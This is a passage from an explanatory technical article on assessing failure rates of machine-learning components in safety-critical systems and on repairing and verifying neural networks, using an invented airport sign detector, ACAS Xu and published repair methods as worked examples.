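The policy clearly requires the developer to fix the fault behind 36 of the 200 misses. If the developer can reasonably redesign the network to accept larger images, the number rises to 66. The snow fault is known but not fixable, so the developer must record the failed repairs. The policy does not apply to the 60 scattered misses, the largest group, because they do not indicate any particular fault.

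A reviewer applying the quantitative policy would start from the 178 misses that remain after excluding the mislabelled images. Burton points out that later processing can often filter out sporadic errors but has more trouble with consecutive ones. The low-sun misses tend to be consecutive, so they matter more than the scattered ones.

### How the sorting can go wrong

Whether a fault counts as fixable depends on how much time and money the developer is willing to commit. A company with a year to spare could redesign the network to recognise distant signs, while one with a deadline next month could call the same fault unfixable. A company that declined to pay for new photographs could even call errors caused by low sun unfixable. A regulator could limit this freedom by making developers state before testing which repairs count as available and how much a repair may worsen performance elsewhere.

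The number of faults also depends on how finely someone divides the errors. In the Apple study, three experts defined 21 groups for one set of detection errors. The study's own method produced 102, and an older method that combined descriptive tags produced 3,666.

A developer could use this choice to hide a fault. Suppose someone divides the 36 low-sun misses by time of day, side of the taxiway and type of aircraft, which leaves twelve groups of three. If the procedure ignores groups with fewer than five images, it will treat all 36 misses as scattered cases. Merging groups can also hide the fault, because a group of all daylight images would have an unremarkable miss rate. Developers should therefore set the grouping rule before they see the results, and reviewers should try a coarser and a finer version.

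The most serious problem is that the eliminative policy covers only known faults, so a developer who searches less has less to fix. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) show in *CAFD* how large this effect could be. They used clustering to estimate that an ImageNet classifier had 5,801 faults, then compared methods for choosing which test images people should label first. With the best method, labelling 500 images revealed about 405 faults, and labelling 6,000 revealed about 3,250. With the weakest method, labelling 6,000 images revealed only about 2,700.

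Under the eliminative policy, a developer who stopped testing after 500 images would have about 405 faults to assess and could release the model sooner than a more careful competitor, although both models would be equally faulty. The quantitative policy creates less incentive to stop testing early if it requires statistical confidence, because a small test leaves too much uncertainty to demonstrate a low failure rate. To make the eliminative policy work, a regulator would also have to specify how to search for faults, including the conditions to cover and the number of images to label, and preferably assign the search to testers who gain nothing from an early release.

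## Measuring the failure rate that a known fault causes

Under the quantitative policy, a developer has to work out how often a known fault will cause failures in service. This rate varies enormously between faults. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, cites problem reports for large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each show up once in 5,000 years of operation, while the most active would each show up once in 19 months.

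The sign detector combines twelve images before it confirms a sign, so the developer needs a calculation that connects the miss rate on test images to the detector's failure rate.

### From the safety objective to a miss rate per image

Pai derives the detector's objective from a *fault tree*, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a system failure. In the tree, the limit for signs that the detector fails to confirm is 4 in 10,000 per flight. An aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, so Pai halves this figure to set the objective of at most 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations with one sign in each.

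The detector fails if the network misses at least seven of the twelve images. Pai treats the images as independent trials with the same miss probability p. The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(12 − i), for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the twelve images are misses. With p at 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1^7 × 0.9^5, or about 0.000047. Adding the terms for eight to twelve misses brings the total to about 0.00005, a quarter of the objective. The total reaches the objective when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which leaves a margin.

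The rule that combines the images therefore makes a mediocre network acceptable, since a network that misses one image in eight gives a detector that misses one sign in 5,000. By the same formula, the per-image miss rate p could rise to about 0.17 if the rule required five detections, and would have to fall to about 0.08 if it required seven. Requiring fewer detections also makes false alerts more likely. Pai leaves false alerts to future work and concedes that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

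The developer must then show that the network meets the requirement. To find how many test images this takes, Pai uses *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits the probability that an average measured on a sample lies far from the true average:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here n is the number of independent samples, ε is the largest acceptable error in the measured rate, and δ is the accepted probability of a larger error. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to one in 1,000. The formula then gives n = 26,393. If the network misses at most 10% of these samples, its true miss rate is very probably below 11.2%.

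Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of the data, so it is pessimistic. Pai suggests that a normal approximation would need fewer samples, and for a miss rate near 0.1 it gives about 6,800. But both numbers are for independent images. The twelve images from one approach to a sign are nearly alike, so together they provide little more information than a single image.

### The same average with a concentrated fault

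The invented low-sun fault shows how much depends on independence. A network with this fault still has an average miss rate of 0.1, so it meets Pai's requirement.

The table applies the binomial formula to each condition separately. This still favours the detector, because it treats the twelve images as independent within each condition.

| Condition | Share of signs | Miss probability per image | Probability that the detector fails | Contribution to the total |
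|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun on wet tarmac | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9995 | 0.009995 |
| Everywhere else | 0.99 | 0.092 | 0.000029 | 0.000029 |
| All signs | 1 | 0.100 | | 0.010 |

The detector fails on about 100 signs in 10,000, which is 50 times the objective and 200 times what the formula gives for the average miss rate. More than 99% of the failures come from the 1% of signs with a very high p, because the probability of seven misses rises steeply with p. The detector could meet its objective with this fault only if low sun on wet tarmac affected fewer than about one sign in 5,800.

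Dependence between images can do similar harm even when nobody can identify a condition that causes it. Suppose the twelve images are three independent views, each repeated four times. Missing two views then produces eight misses, which is enough for a failure, so the probability of failure is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If all twelve images always gave the same result, the probability would be 10%.

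Unless the misses are independent, an average miss rate of 0.1 guarantees only that the detector fails on at most 17% of signs, whereas the objective is 0.02%. The network makes 1.2 misses per sign on average, and each failure requires at least seven, so the detector can fail on at most 1.2/7 of signs.

### How Pai defends the assumption

Pai acknowledges that successive camera images are correlated and that the detector does not meet the independence condition, but gives two reasons for using the binomial formula anyway. First, random behaviour lies between the ideal case, in which the network is always right, and the worst case, in which it is always wrong. Pai concludes that requirements derived from random behaviour meet the objective by construction. Second, the formula only sets the requirements, and developers must verify the finished detector with data that keep their natural dependence.

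The low-sun fault is a counterexample to the first argument if "requirements" means the miss rate per image, because the network meets that rate and the detector still fails far too often. The second argument is sound because Pai's list of requirements also includes the objective, as a limit on unconfirmed signs. Testing the detector on complete approaches would soon reveal the problem. In 26,393 approaches that match real use, a detector with the low-sun fault would fail about 260 times, compared with about five times for one that only just met the objective.

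Another of Pai's requirements limits misses to 18.7% of the images in a sequence. Low-sun approaches would exceed this limit, with about eleven misses in twelve images. But three misses in twelve also exceed it, and a network whose misses are independent and occur at a rate of 0.1 would have three or more in one approach out of nine. A good detector would therefore fail the requirement if the limit applied to every sequence.

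Whether the detector is acceptable should therefore depend on a test of the whole detector in which each trial is one complete approach. The figure of 0.1 per image is still useful as a training target.

### Estimating what one fault contributes

The low-sun calculation is an example of a general method. The developer divides the operational domain into conditions that do not overlap and adds up their contributions:

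P(failure) = Σ f · q

For each condition, f is the share of uses in which it occurs and q is the probability of failure when it does. Weather records and airport logs can provide f, while q comes from tests in that condition.

Both f and q are estimates, so the developer needs an upper bound for each. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 recorded approaches took place in low sun on wet tarmac, which makes the best estimate of f 1%. A true share of 1.7% would produce ten or fewer such approaches only about 5% of the time, so 1.7% is an upper bound with 95% confidence. Since the detector fails on almost every sign in these conditions, the fault could cause failures in up to 1.7% of taxi operations. Measuring q more precisely would not help, because even the lowest plausible value of f puts the detector over its limit.

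The calculation can also show that a suspected fault adds little to the failure rate. Suppose the network misses more images than usual on wet tarmac under cloud, and this condition is also present in 10 of 1,000 recorded approaches. Suppose too that the detector still confirmed the sign in all 300 test approaches under this condition. If q were 1%, the chance of 300 successes would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The upper bound on q is therefore 1%, and the bound on the contribution is 1.7% × 1%, or 1.7 in 10,000. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 90%.

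A tester who sampled approaches at random would need about 30,000 of them to meet this condition 300 times. A list of known and suspected faults therefore lets the tester measure the failure rate with far fewer tests, even though the quantitative policy doesn't require a list. The clearance is only partial, because a rate of 1.7 in 10,000 would use up most of the budget for the whole detector. The developer would need more tests to lower the bound.

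*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) divides a model's total error rate by cause instead of by condition. *Estimation error* is how much more often the trained network errs than the best network with the same design, and would include the low-sun misses that retraining can cure. *Approximation error* comes from the design itself, as when the network shrinks a distant sign to a few pixels. *Bayes error* is the error that even the best possible classifier would make, such as missing signs that a vehicle hides completely. This division helps a developer see which remedy could lower the error rate, but all three parts count towards the total.

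### How many failure-free trials a rate requires

If a system fails with probability p per trial, it completes n independent trials without failure with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough successful trials to make this probability 1% or less:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 4.6 / p

Littlewood calculates that an emergency shutdown system must handle about 4,600 demands without failure to show, with 99% confidence, that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands. A rate of 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000. For 95% confidence, the multiplier drops from 4.6 to 3.0, so the figures are about 3,000 and 30,000. Engineers ran a test of about 46,000 demands on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, but the test cases were not statistically representative of real demands, so they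 could not directly support a reliability claim. Experts who weighed all the evidence settled on a rate of 1 in 1,000, although the original requirement was 1 in 10,000.

Showing that the sign detector meets its objective of 2 in 10,000 requires about 23,000 approaches without a failure, which is close to Pai's 26,393 independent images. If each of those images has to come from a different approach, the developer could record each whole approach and test the objective directly.

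A tester can plan in advance to allow some failures by running more trials. The sign detector would need about 33,000 trials to allow one failure, or 66,000 to allow five. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, are therefore too strict when they write that the models require a test without failures and that a tester who sees one must start again. They are right that a change to the software normally restarts the count.

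For systems that run continuously, the same reasoning applies to hours of operation. The table compares the aviation limits with the flying time of the fleet in Rushby's calculation, which has 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Severity | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence | Time the fleet would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 6 days |
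| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 | 18 months |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 46 million | 150 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 15,000 years |

Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, that also gives the figure of 4.6 billion hours. They cite a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli on the same obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year, and Littlewood repeats their rule of thumb that a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has only a 50:50 chance of running for another t₀ hours without failure.

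The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if the assessor initially considers all failure rates equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of running t more hours without failure is then t₀ / (t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. Strigini and Povyakalo obtained a higher chance by allowing for the possibility that the program is perfect, but a learned model cannot be perfect.

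Direct testing can therefore support a learned function whose failure has minor effects and, with a large effort, one whose failure has major effects. It cannot support functions in the two higher grades before the aircraft enter service. The draft aviation standard for machine learning from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) has a similar limit, covering models only up to assurance level C, the level for major effects.

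### Estimating the rate for a neural network

Two research groups have tried to get more information from each test than a simple count of failures provides. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply the sum of f · q to very small regions of the input space. Their method has four steps:

1. They divide the possible inputs into cells. Each cell is smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different correct answers, so a single answer should be correct throughout the cell.
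2. They estimate how often inputs fall into each cell by smoothing the distribution of data collected in use.
3. They run the classifier on random inputs from the cell and count the wrong answers.
4. They multiply the two estimates for each cell, add up the products, and calculate an upper bound from the statistical uncertainty in both.

They demonstrated the method on a challenge from the railway company Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a point in a square. They divided the square into 62,500 cells. They also created two similar data sets, one with sparse training data and one with dense.

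| Data set | Errors on test data | Estimated error rate | Upper bound (97.5% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

In all three cases, the classifier's error rate on test data was well above the upper bound. One possible reason is how the method treats cells that contain no labelled data. It takes the classifier's most common answer in each of these cells as correct, assuming that the classifier does better than chance in every cell. If the classifier is wrong almost everywhere in a cell, the method counts its errors as successes.

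A serious known fault violates this assumption. If a cell of low-sun images had no labels, the method would treat "no sign" as correct and record an error rate of 10% instead of 90%. Developers who use the method should therefore supply labelled images for every condition in which the model is known to fail.

The narrow bounds also depend on the assumption that the collected data match real use. Dong and colleagues concede that the data may not, because developers often balance training data across classes. For camera images, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method compresses the images into a few features and tests only a sample of cells. Testing each cell took almost seven seconds for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, compared with 0.04 seconds for the Siemens challenge.

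Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, estimated the failure rate of a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Their limit was 1 failure in 10,000 approaches. Demonstrating directly that the network meets this limit would take 46,000 approaches without failure, but their reserved test set had 3,488 real images from only nine flights.

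They used a *statistical verifier*, a program that chooses which simulated cases to test. The user describes the operational domain as a few quantities, with a probability for each value. In the demonstration, these were the distance to the runway (up to 4 nautical miles) and the angle of descent. The verifier runs the network at selected points and fits a simpler model that predicts where the network fails. It uses this model to choose more points, then weights the predicted failures by each situation's probability.

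The team stopped after 33 rounds to illustrate an unsatisfactory result, an estimate of 5.8 failures in 1,000, or 58 times the limit. They describe three possible responses. The operator could switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, which would meet the limit but exclude about 18% of the domain, by the team's own distribution of distances. The developers could improve the network where it fails. They would be given only a general description of the failures so that they could not train on the test cases. Or the team could fly the selected cases to check the simulator.

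The method finds failure regions with very few tests, but Durand and colleagues give no confidence bound for their estimate. The verifier also explores only the quantities that the user lists, so a search over distance and angle would miss a fault that depends on wet tarmac.

As with the sign detector, the estimate and the limit are also in different units. The verifier draws distances at random, so it estimates the failure rate at a random moment during a landing, while the limit applies to a whole approach. A network that always failed beyond 3 nautical miles would fail at about 4% of random moments, but it would fail during every approach that starts farther out.

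### Whether a deterministic model has a failure rate

Some safety engineers reject all calculations of a model's failure rate because a frozen model always gives the same answer to the same input. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, raised the question on a mailing list of safety engineers and called it already controversial. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had accepted failure rates for learned models in its guidance, which Pai thought contradicted the agency's view that software has no failure rate.

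Daniels and Tudor argue that the usual models require software to have the same probability of success on every run, and that real software rarely does. In one of their examples, a program counts its own runs and gives a wrong output when the counter overflows. It succeeds 65,535 times, then fails on the next run. In another, a program cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for about 35,000 hours before failing on 29 February 2020.

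Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that both examples violate the assumptions of the models they are meant to discredit. A valid trial has a defined starting state and one of two outcomes, and its probability of success does not depend on earlier trials. The counter makes each trial depend on earlier ones, which engineers can prevent by clearing the memory before each trial. In the second example, the date is an input, and nobody should draw conclusions about dates that the tests did not include. Ladkin agrees with Daniels and Tudor that engineers should not copy the numbers from the IEC 61508 table without checking these conditions.

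Littlewood attributes the uncertainty to which inputs arrive and when, as in Pai's sum over inputs. Engineers therefore need probabilities for design faults as much as for worn-out parts.

This answers the objection in principle, and the sign detector can satisfy Ladkin's rules. The network keeps no memory of earlier images, so the counter example does not apply to it. The rule that combines the images keeps the last twelve in memory, which is another reason to count a complete approach as one trial and to clear that memory before each trial.

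The leap-day example is harder to dismiss because tests can miss the condition that triggers a fault. If the testers collect all their approaches around noon in summer, the data will contain no low sun on wet tarmac, and even 23,000 successes will give no information about it. Ladkin replies that any claim should be limited to the conditions the tests covered, but a developer can respect that limit only by knowing which conditions matter. A known fault is easier to assess because the developer can look up how often its condition occurs. An unknown fault can go unnoticed, despite a low measured failure rate, until its condition arises in service.

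Bensalem and colleagues still favour probabilities for learned models, because the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour in a complex system is too blurred to map exactly. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) considers it an open question how engineers can verify machine-learning components for safety-critical use at all.

Daniels and Tudor also point out that defects cluster. In one library of numerical software, about 80% of the components had no defects, so finding a defect in a component is a reason to expect more there. They know of no failure-rate model that accounts for this. Learned models may not follow the same pattern, but a developer who has found the low-sun fault has good reason to test similar conditions, such as low sun on dry tarmac or floodlights on wet tarmac, before relying on a low rate for "everywhere else".

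## Repairing a known fault and checking the repair

The low-sun fault makes the sign detector fail on about 100 signs in 10,000, while its objective allows 2. To remove the fault, the developer has to change the network's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer must then check whether the network recognises signs in low sun and still recognises the signs it recognised before.

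### Retraining with targeted data

The simplest remedy is more data. The developer photographs more no-entry signs in low sun on wet tarmac, labels the images, adds them to the original training set and trains the network again. Training uses *gradient descent*, in which a program measures the network's error on a few images, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. *Fine-tuning* takes less computation because it starts from the trained network and uses only a small set of images.

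Neither retraining nor fine-tuning guarantees that the fault will disappear. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that retraining can take weeks and introduce new faults, and that fine-tuning may make a network forget what it learned from the original data. They measured this forgetting in SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 *parameters* (weights and similar adjustable numbers). Before fine-tuning, it correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary photographs in nine classes, but only 18.6% of 752 photographs that image classifiers commonly get wrong. After fine-tuning, it classified all 752 correctly, but its accuracy on the ordinary photographs fell by 13 to 15 percentage points.

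A gentler version of fine-tuning, which changed one layer and stopped early, lost no accuracy on the ordinary photographs but still got about four in five of the difficult ones wrong. The experiment did not include full retraining. Mixing the old training images with the new ones would probably reduce accuracy less than fine-tuning did.

### Calculating the smallest change that works

A developer can calculate which change will correct the output instead of adjusting weights by trial and error. Many networks use units that output zero when their input is negative and are active when it is positive, passing it on unchanged. As long as the same units stay active, the network's output is a linear function of its input. But changing a weight alters both that function and the set of active units, so the output can respond in complicated ways.

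Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these two effects by running two copies of the network. The first copy determines which units are on, and its weights stay fixed. The second computes the output, and the repair changes the weights in one of its layers. For any given input, the output then varies linearly with the change in those weights.

In their example, a tiny network gives −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The specification requires an output between −1 and −0.8 for the first input and between −0.2 and 0 for the second. If a, b and c are the changes to three weights, the new outputs are:

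output(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5a

output(1.5) = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

Setting a to 0.6 and both b and c to 0.68 meets both requirements, and no solution can keep all three changes below 0.68. For a real network, engineers can use *linear programming*, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find the smallest change or prove that no change to that layer will work.

The same method can repair a whole region of inputs. If the same units are on throughout a flat-sided region, an output that meets a linear requirement at every corner also meets it everywhere inside. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore cut the region wherever a unit switches on or off, and repair the corners of all the pieces. In practice, they could do this only for lines and two-dimensional slices.

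One test of the repair method used a network that classifies handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits, the repair guaranteed the correct answer at every point on the line between a clear image and a foggy one. Changing the second of the network's three layers lowered accuracy on clear digits by 2.4 percentage points, and changing the third lowered it by 5.9. On the full set of 10,000 foggy digits, accuracy rose from 19.5% to 62.4% with the second-layer repair and to 65.5% with the third-layer repair. One network fine-tuned without this guarantee did better on the foggy set, reaching 79.5%, and lost 3.2 points on clear digits.

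### Repairing larger networks

A repair that adds parts to a network can make it too slow. In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier method that adds a small patch network for each faulty region. The method made a digit classifier 2,117 times larger, and the repaired classifier took a minute to process one image. The sign detector has little more than a second to process twelve images.

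Tao and colleagues keep the network's design and change only its parameters. Their method adds conditions that fix which units are on at the points under repair. This makes the requirements linear, so a linear program can search for the new parameters. The conditions are stricter than necessary, so the search can miss a repair that exists.

The method also needs a list of the region's corners. If each of the 784 pixels in a digit image can vary independently, the region has 2^784 corners, which no computer can list. Tao and colleagues applied the method to 16 independently varying pixels, which give 65,536 corners, in under four hours.

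Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, calculate upper and lower limits on the network's outputs over the whole region instead of listing the region's corners. They write these limits as linear conditions on the network's parameters, then find a small change to those parameters that brings the limits within the permitted range. Their tool repaired all 423 violations of single properties in a standard set, each within 45 seconds. The set had no data for measuring how much the repairs reduced accuracy, so they measured that on other networks.

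| Method | Network and parameters | What the repair guarantees | Accuracy lost elsewhere, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | SqueezeNet, 0.7 million | Nothing | 13.4 to 15.4 |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | SqueezeNet, 0.7 million | 752 listed images | 5.3 |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | Digit classifier, 88,010 | 100 lines from clear to foggy digits | 2.4 or 5.9 |
| Tao and colleagues | ResNet152 image classifier, about 60 million | Listed images | 1.3 |
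| Tao and Thakur | CIFAR-10 classifier, 17.2 million | 50 foggy images and tiny changes to them | 4.0 |
| Tao and Thakur | TinyImageNet classifier, 51.9 million | 50 foggy images and tiny changes to them | 0.7 |

The "tiny changes" in the last two rows alter each pixel by at most half a brightness level out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and one level for TinyImageNet.

Repairs can reduce accuracy much more in networks whose units do not switch cleanly on and off. Tao and colleagues repaired digit classifiers with GELU units, a smooth type common in language models. Correcting one foggy digit lowered accuracy on clear digits by 0.05 points, but correcting 100 lowered it by 42 points.

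Later work has extended these methods to other designs and requirements. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) repairs a newer type of image network so that its answers for a listed set of images are guaranteed to be correct. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) constrains how strongly the output responds to changes in the input, a method tested on the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies provable repair to the final layer of biased classifiers. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) adapts last-layer repair to the mathematical certificates that show a controller avoids unsafe states.

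These methods could guarantee that the sign detector answers correctly on the 36 low-sun images the testers found and on very similar images. The guarantee would not cover all signs in low sun on wet tarmac, because nobody can express that condition as limits on pixel values.

### Proving that a fault is gone: ACAS Xu

Formal verification can show that a fault is gone from a whole region of inputs if the region can be described exactly in numbers. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. It chooses each advisory from a large set of calculated scores, which researchers trained neural networks to replace. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) warns that a wrong advisory could steer an aircraft towards the one it is meant to avoid.

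The usual test set has 45 small networks with 300 units each. Five numbers describe the encounter, and the network chooses among five advisories. Researchers wrote ten safety properties, each of which restricts the advisories in some range of encounters. Many modern verifiers check such a property in four steps:

1. The verifier calculates limits on each output over the whole range. The true outputs always lie within these limits.
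2. If every output within the limits satisfies the property, the verifier has proved it.
3. Otherwise, the verifier searches for a counterexample.
4. If it finds none, it splits the range into smaller parts and repeats the process on each.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues found that one of the networks violated some of the properties it was meant to satisfy. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired it for one property on ten two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional input space. The guarantee covered only those slices, and 290 of 5,466 known violations elsewhere remained after the repair.

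Tao and colleagues first repaired the same network in 24 small boxes. This removed all 169,625 of the other violations they tested, but it also made 0.6% of about 284 million safe points unsafe, creating about 1.7 million new violations. They then divided the entire valid input space into 27,600 pieces and repaired them all together in 102 seconds. The resulting network provably satisfies all five properties that apply to it, so this repair cannot have introduced new violations of them.

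That is the strongest result possible under an eliminative policy, but it covers only the five properties. Tao and colleagues do not report how good the repaired network's advice is otherwise. A developer could check this by comparing its advisories with those from the original scores.

### Verification of larger networks

Verification has become much faster since 2017. The first ACAS Xu checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the organisers now allow each check 116 seconds. The winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It solved at least some of the tasks for the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Sahu and Carlan's limit of a few thousand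 neurons is therefore out of date.

The regions checked are still very small for images. One set of tasks concerns a camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. In another, researchers trained six image classifiers to be easy to verify and then checked 60,000 small regions around test images. About 5% of the checks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds. Making the classifiers verifiable also reduced their accuracy, and even the best of them got only 85% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right.

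Verifiers can also be wrong. The winning tool gave one incorrect result, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that other programs can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) makes a similar point about repair tools, which search among continuous weights and then round the result. A developer should therefore verify the rounded network that will run on the aircraft.

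*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates a property, instead of proving that it never does. This related technique suits the quantitative policy.

### Regression and negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measure regression by counting *negative flips*, inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A *positive flip* is the reverse. The two are related to the overall error rate by:

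new error rate − old error rate = negative flips − positive flips

Here both kinds of flip are shares of all inputs. If accuracy stays at 90%, there may have been no flips, or the new model may have introduced errors on 5% of inputs and corrected errors on another 5%. The accuracy losses in the table above are also net figures, so the share of negative flips may be larger than the loss.

The ACAS Xu experiments directly counted the points that the network handled correctly before a repair but incorrectly after it. Fine-tuning caused errors on 650 of 5,466 previously correct points, or 12%. Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair caused no errors on those points, and the first repair by Tao and colleagues caused errors on 0.6% of a much larger sample.

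Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips by training the new model to agree with the old one, with extra weight on examples the old one got right. They found that using a group of networks as the old model reduced negative flips further without affecting the new model's accuracy. But checking only the model's answers may miss some damage. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates that make a model easier to fool with small changes to an input.

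### The repaired sign detector

In the sorting example, a trial retraining cured the low-sun fault without harm elsewhere. Suppose that the full retraining goes less well. The miss probability per image falls from 0.9 to 0.2 in low sun on wet tarmac, but rises from 0.092 to 0.13 everywhere else. The same binomial calculation as before gives these failure rates:

| Condition | Share of signs | Miss probability before | Miss probability after | Failures per 10,000 signs before | Failures per 10,000 signs after |
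|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun on wet tarmac | 1% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Everywhere else | 99% | 0.092 | 0.13 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| All signs | 100% | 0.100 | 0.131 | 100 | 3.1 |

The repair largely removed the known fault, and the detector now fails about 32 times less often. But its failure rate still exceeds the objective of 2 in 10,000, and nearly nine-tenths of the remaining failures come from conditions in which the old network worked well. The average miss rate per image is misleading here, because it rose from 10% to 13% while the detector became much safer.

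A reviewer following the eliminative policy might accept this detector, because the listed fault has shrunk to a slight weakness and the new misses do not count as a fault if they share no identifiable condition. A reviewer following the quantitative policy would reject both versions. To meet the objective with the low-sun result unchanged, the developer would have to keep the miss probability elsewhere just below 0.12.

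The figure of 3.1 assumes that the new misses are spread evenly. If they all fell on signs at night, which make up 5% of the other signs, the miss probability there would rise to about 0.85. The detector would then fail on nearly all of those signs, or about 490 signs in 10,000, which is a worse fault than the one the repair fixed. The developer should therefore list the negative flips and group them by shared condition, as with the original misses.

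### Why repair cases cannot serve as test cases

A successfully repaired network passes every case used in the repair, but this is poor evidence that the fault is gone. Sotoudeh and Thakur's repaired network was guaranteed to read all 100 foggy digits in the repair set, but it read only about 65% of foggy digits in general. If the developer of the sign detector retrains on the 36 low-sun images and then tests on them, a perfect score may only mean that the network has learned those 36 images.

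Removing the 36 images from the test set would leave too few difficult low-sun cases, so the developer needs new images from other days and preferably other airports. Frames from the same approaches would be nearly identical to those used in the repair.

Test data also lose their independence when a developer uses them to choose between repairs. For SqueezeNet, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired each of ten layers separately and reported the repair that reduced accuracy least on about 500 ordinary photographs. They used the same photographs to choose the layer and to measure the loss, so the 5.3-point loss in the table may be slightly too low.

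Repeated repair attempts raise the chance that a faulty version passes by luck, even if each version is tested on new data. A detector with a true failure rate of 2 in 10,000 signs has about a 1% chance of completing 23,000 approaches without a failure. If the developer produces 20 such versions and tests each on new approaches, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. To keep the overall chance at 1%, each test would need about 38,000 approaches without a failure. A developer should therefore record every attempt and keep one test set away from the repair team until the end.

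The old test images are still useful for finding negative flips, where the old network recognised a sign and the new one misses it. Each such flip is a real regression, however the image was used before. But finding no flips on these images cannot establish a failure rate.

After retraining, three further tests need repeating:

- Complete approaches that match real use, with the count of successes restarted from zero.
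- Conditions close to the repaired one, such as low sun on dry tarmac.
- False alerts, because a network that has learned to find faint signs in glare may also find signs where there are none.

If the developer had proved any properties of the old network, the verifier must also run again.

### Adams's case against fixing everything

The risk of regression led to an early argument for leaving some faults alone. In 1984, Edward Adams published an analysis of design errors that IBM's customers had reported between 1975 and 1980. Littlewood's figures for very rare faults come from these data. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, writes that a third of the reports concerned faults that would each cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months of operation, or 5,000 years.

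Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, treats that third as a share of the reports and concludes that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures, because it cannot reveal faults this rare. That follows only if the reports are representative of failures. If the third is a share of the faults, the rare ones cause far less than a third of the failures. One of the most active faults, which appears every 19 months, causes as many failures as about 3,200 faults that each appear every 60,000 months.

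Adams pointed out that a fix can itself contain a design error. Let r be the probability that a fix introduces a new fault, and θ_new the rate at which that fault would cause failures. A fix for a known fault with rate θ_k then lowers the expected failure rate only if:

θ_k > r · θ_new

If the known fault appears once every 60,000 months and a new one would appear once every 19 months, the fix does more harm than good whenever r exceeds about 1 in 3,200. Adams concluded that most of the benefit comes from removing a small number of active faults early. For most faults that turn up after hundreds of months of use, a typical customer is better off waiting until the fault causes trouble than installing the fix in advance.

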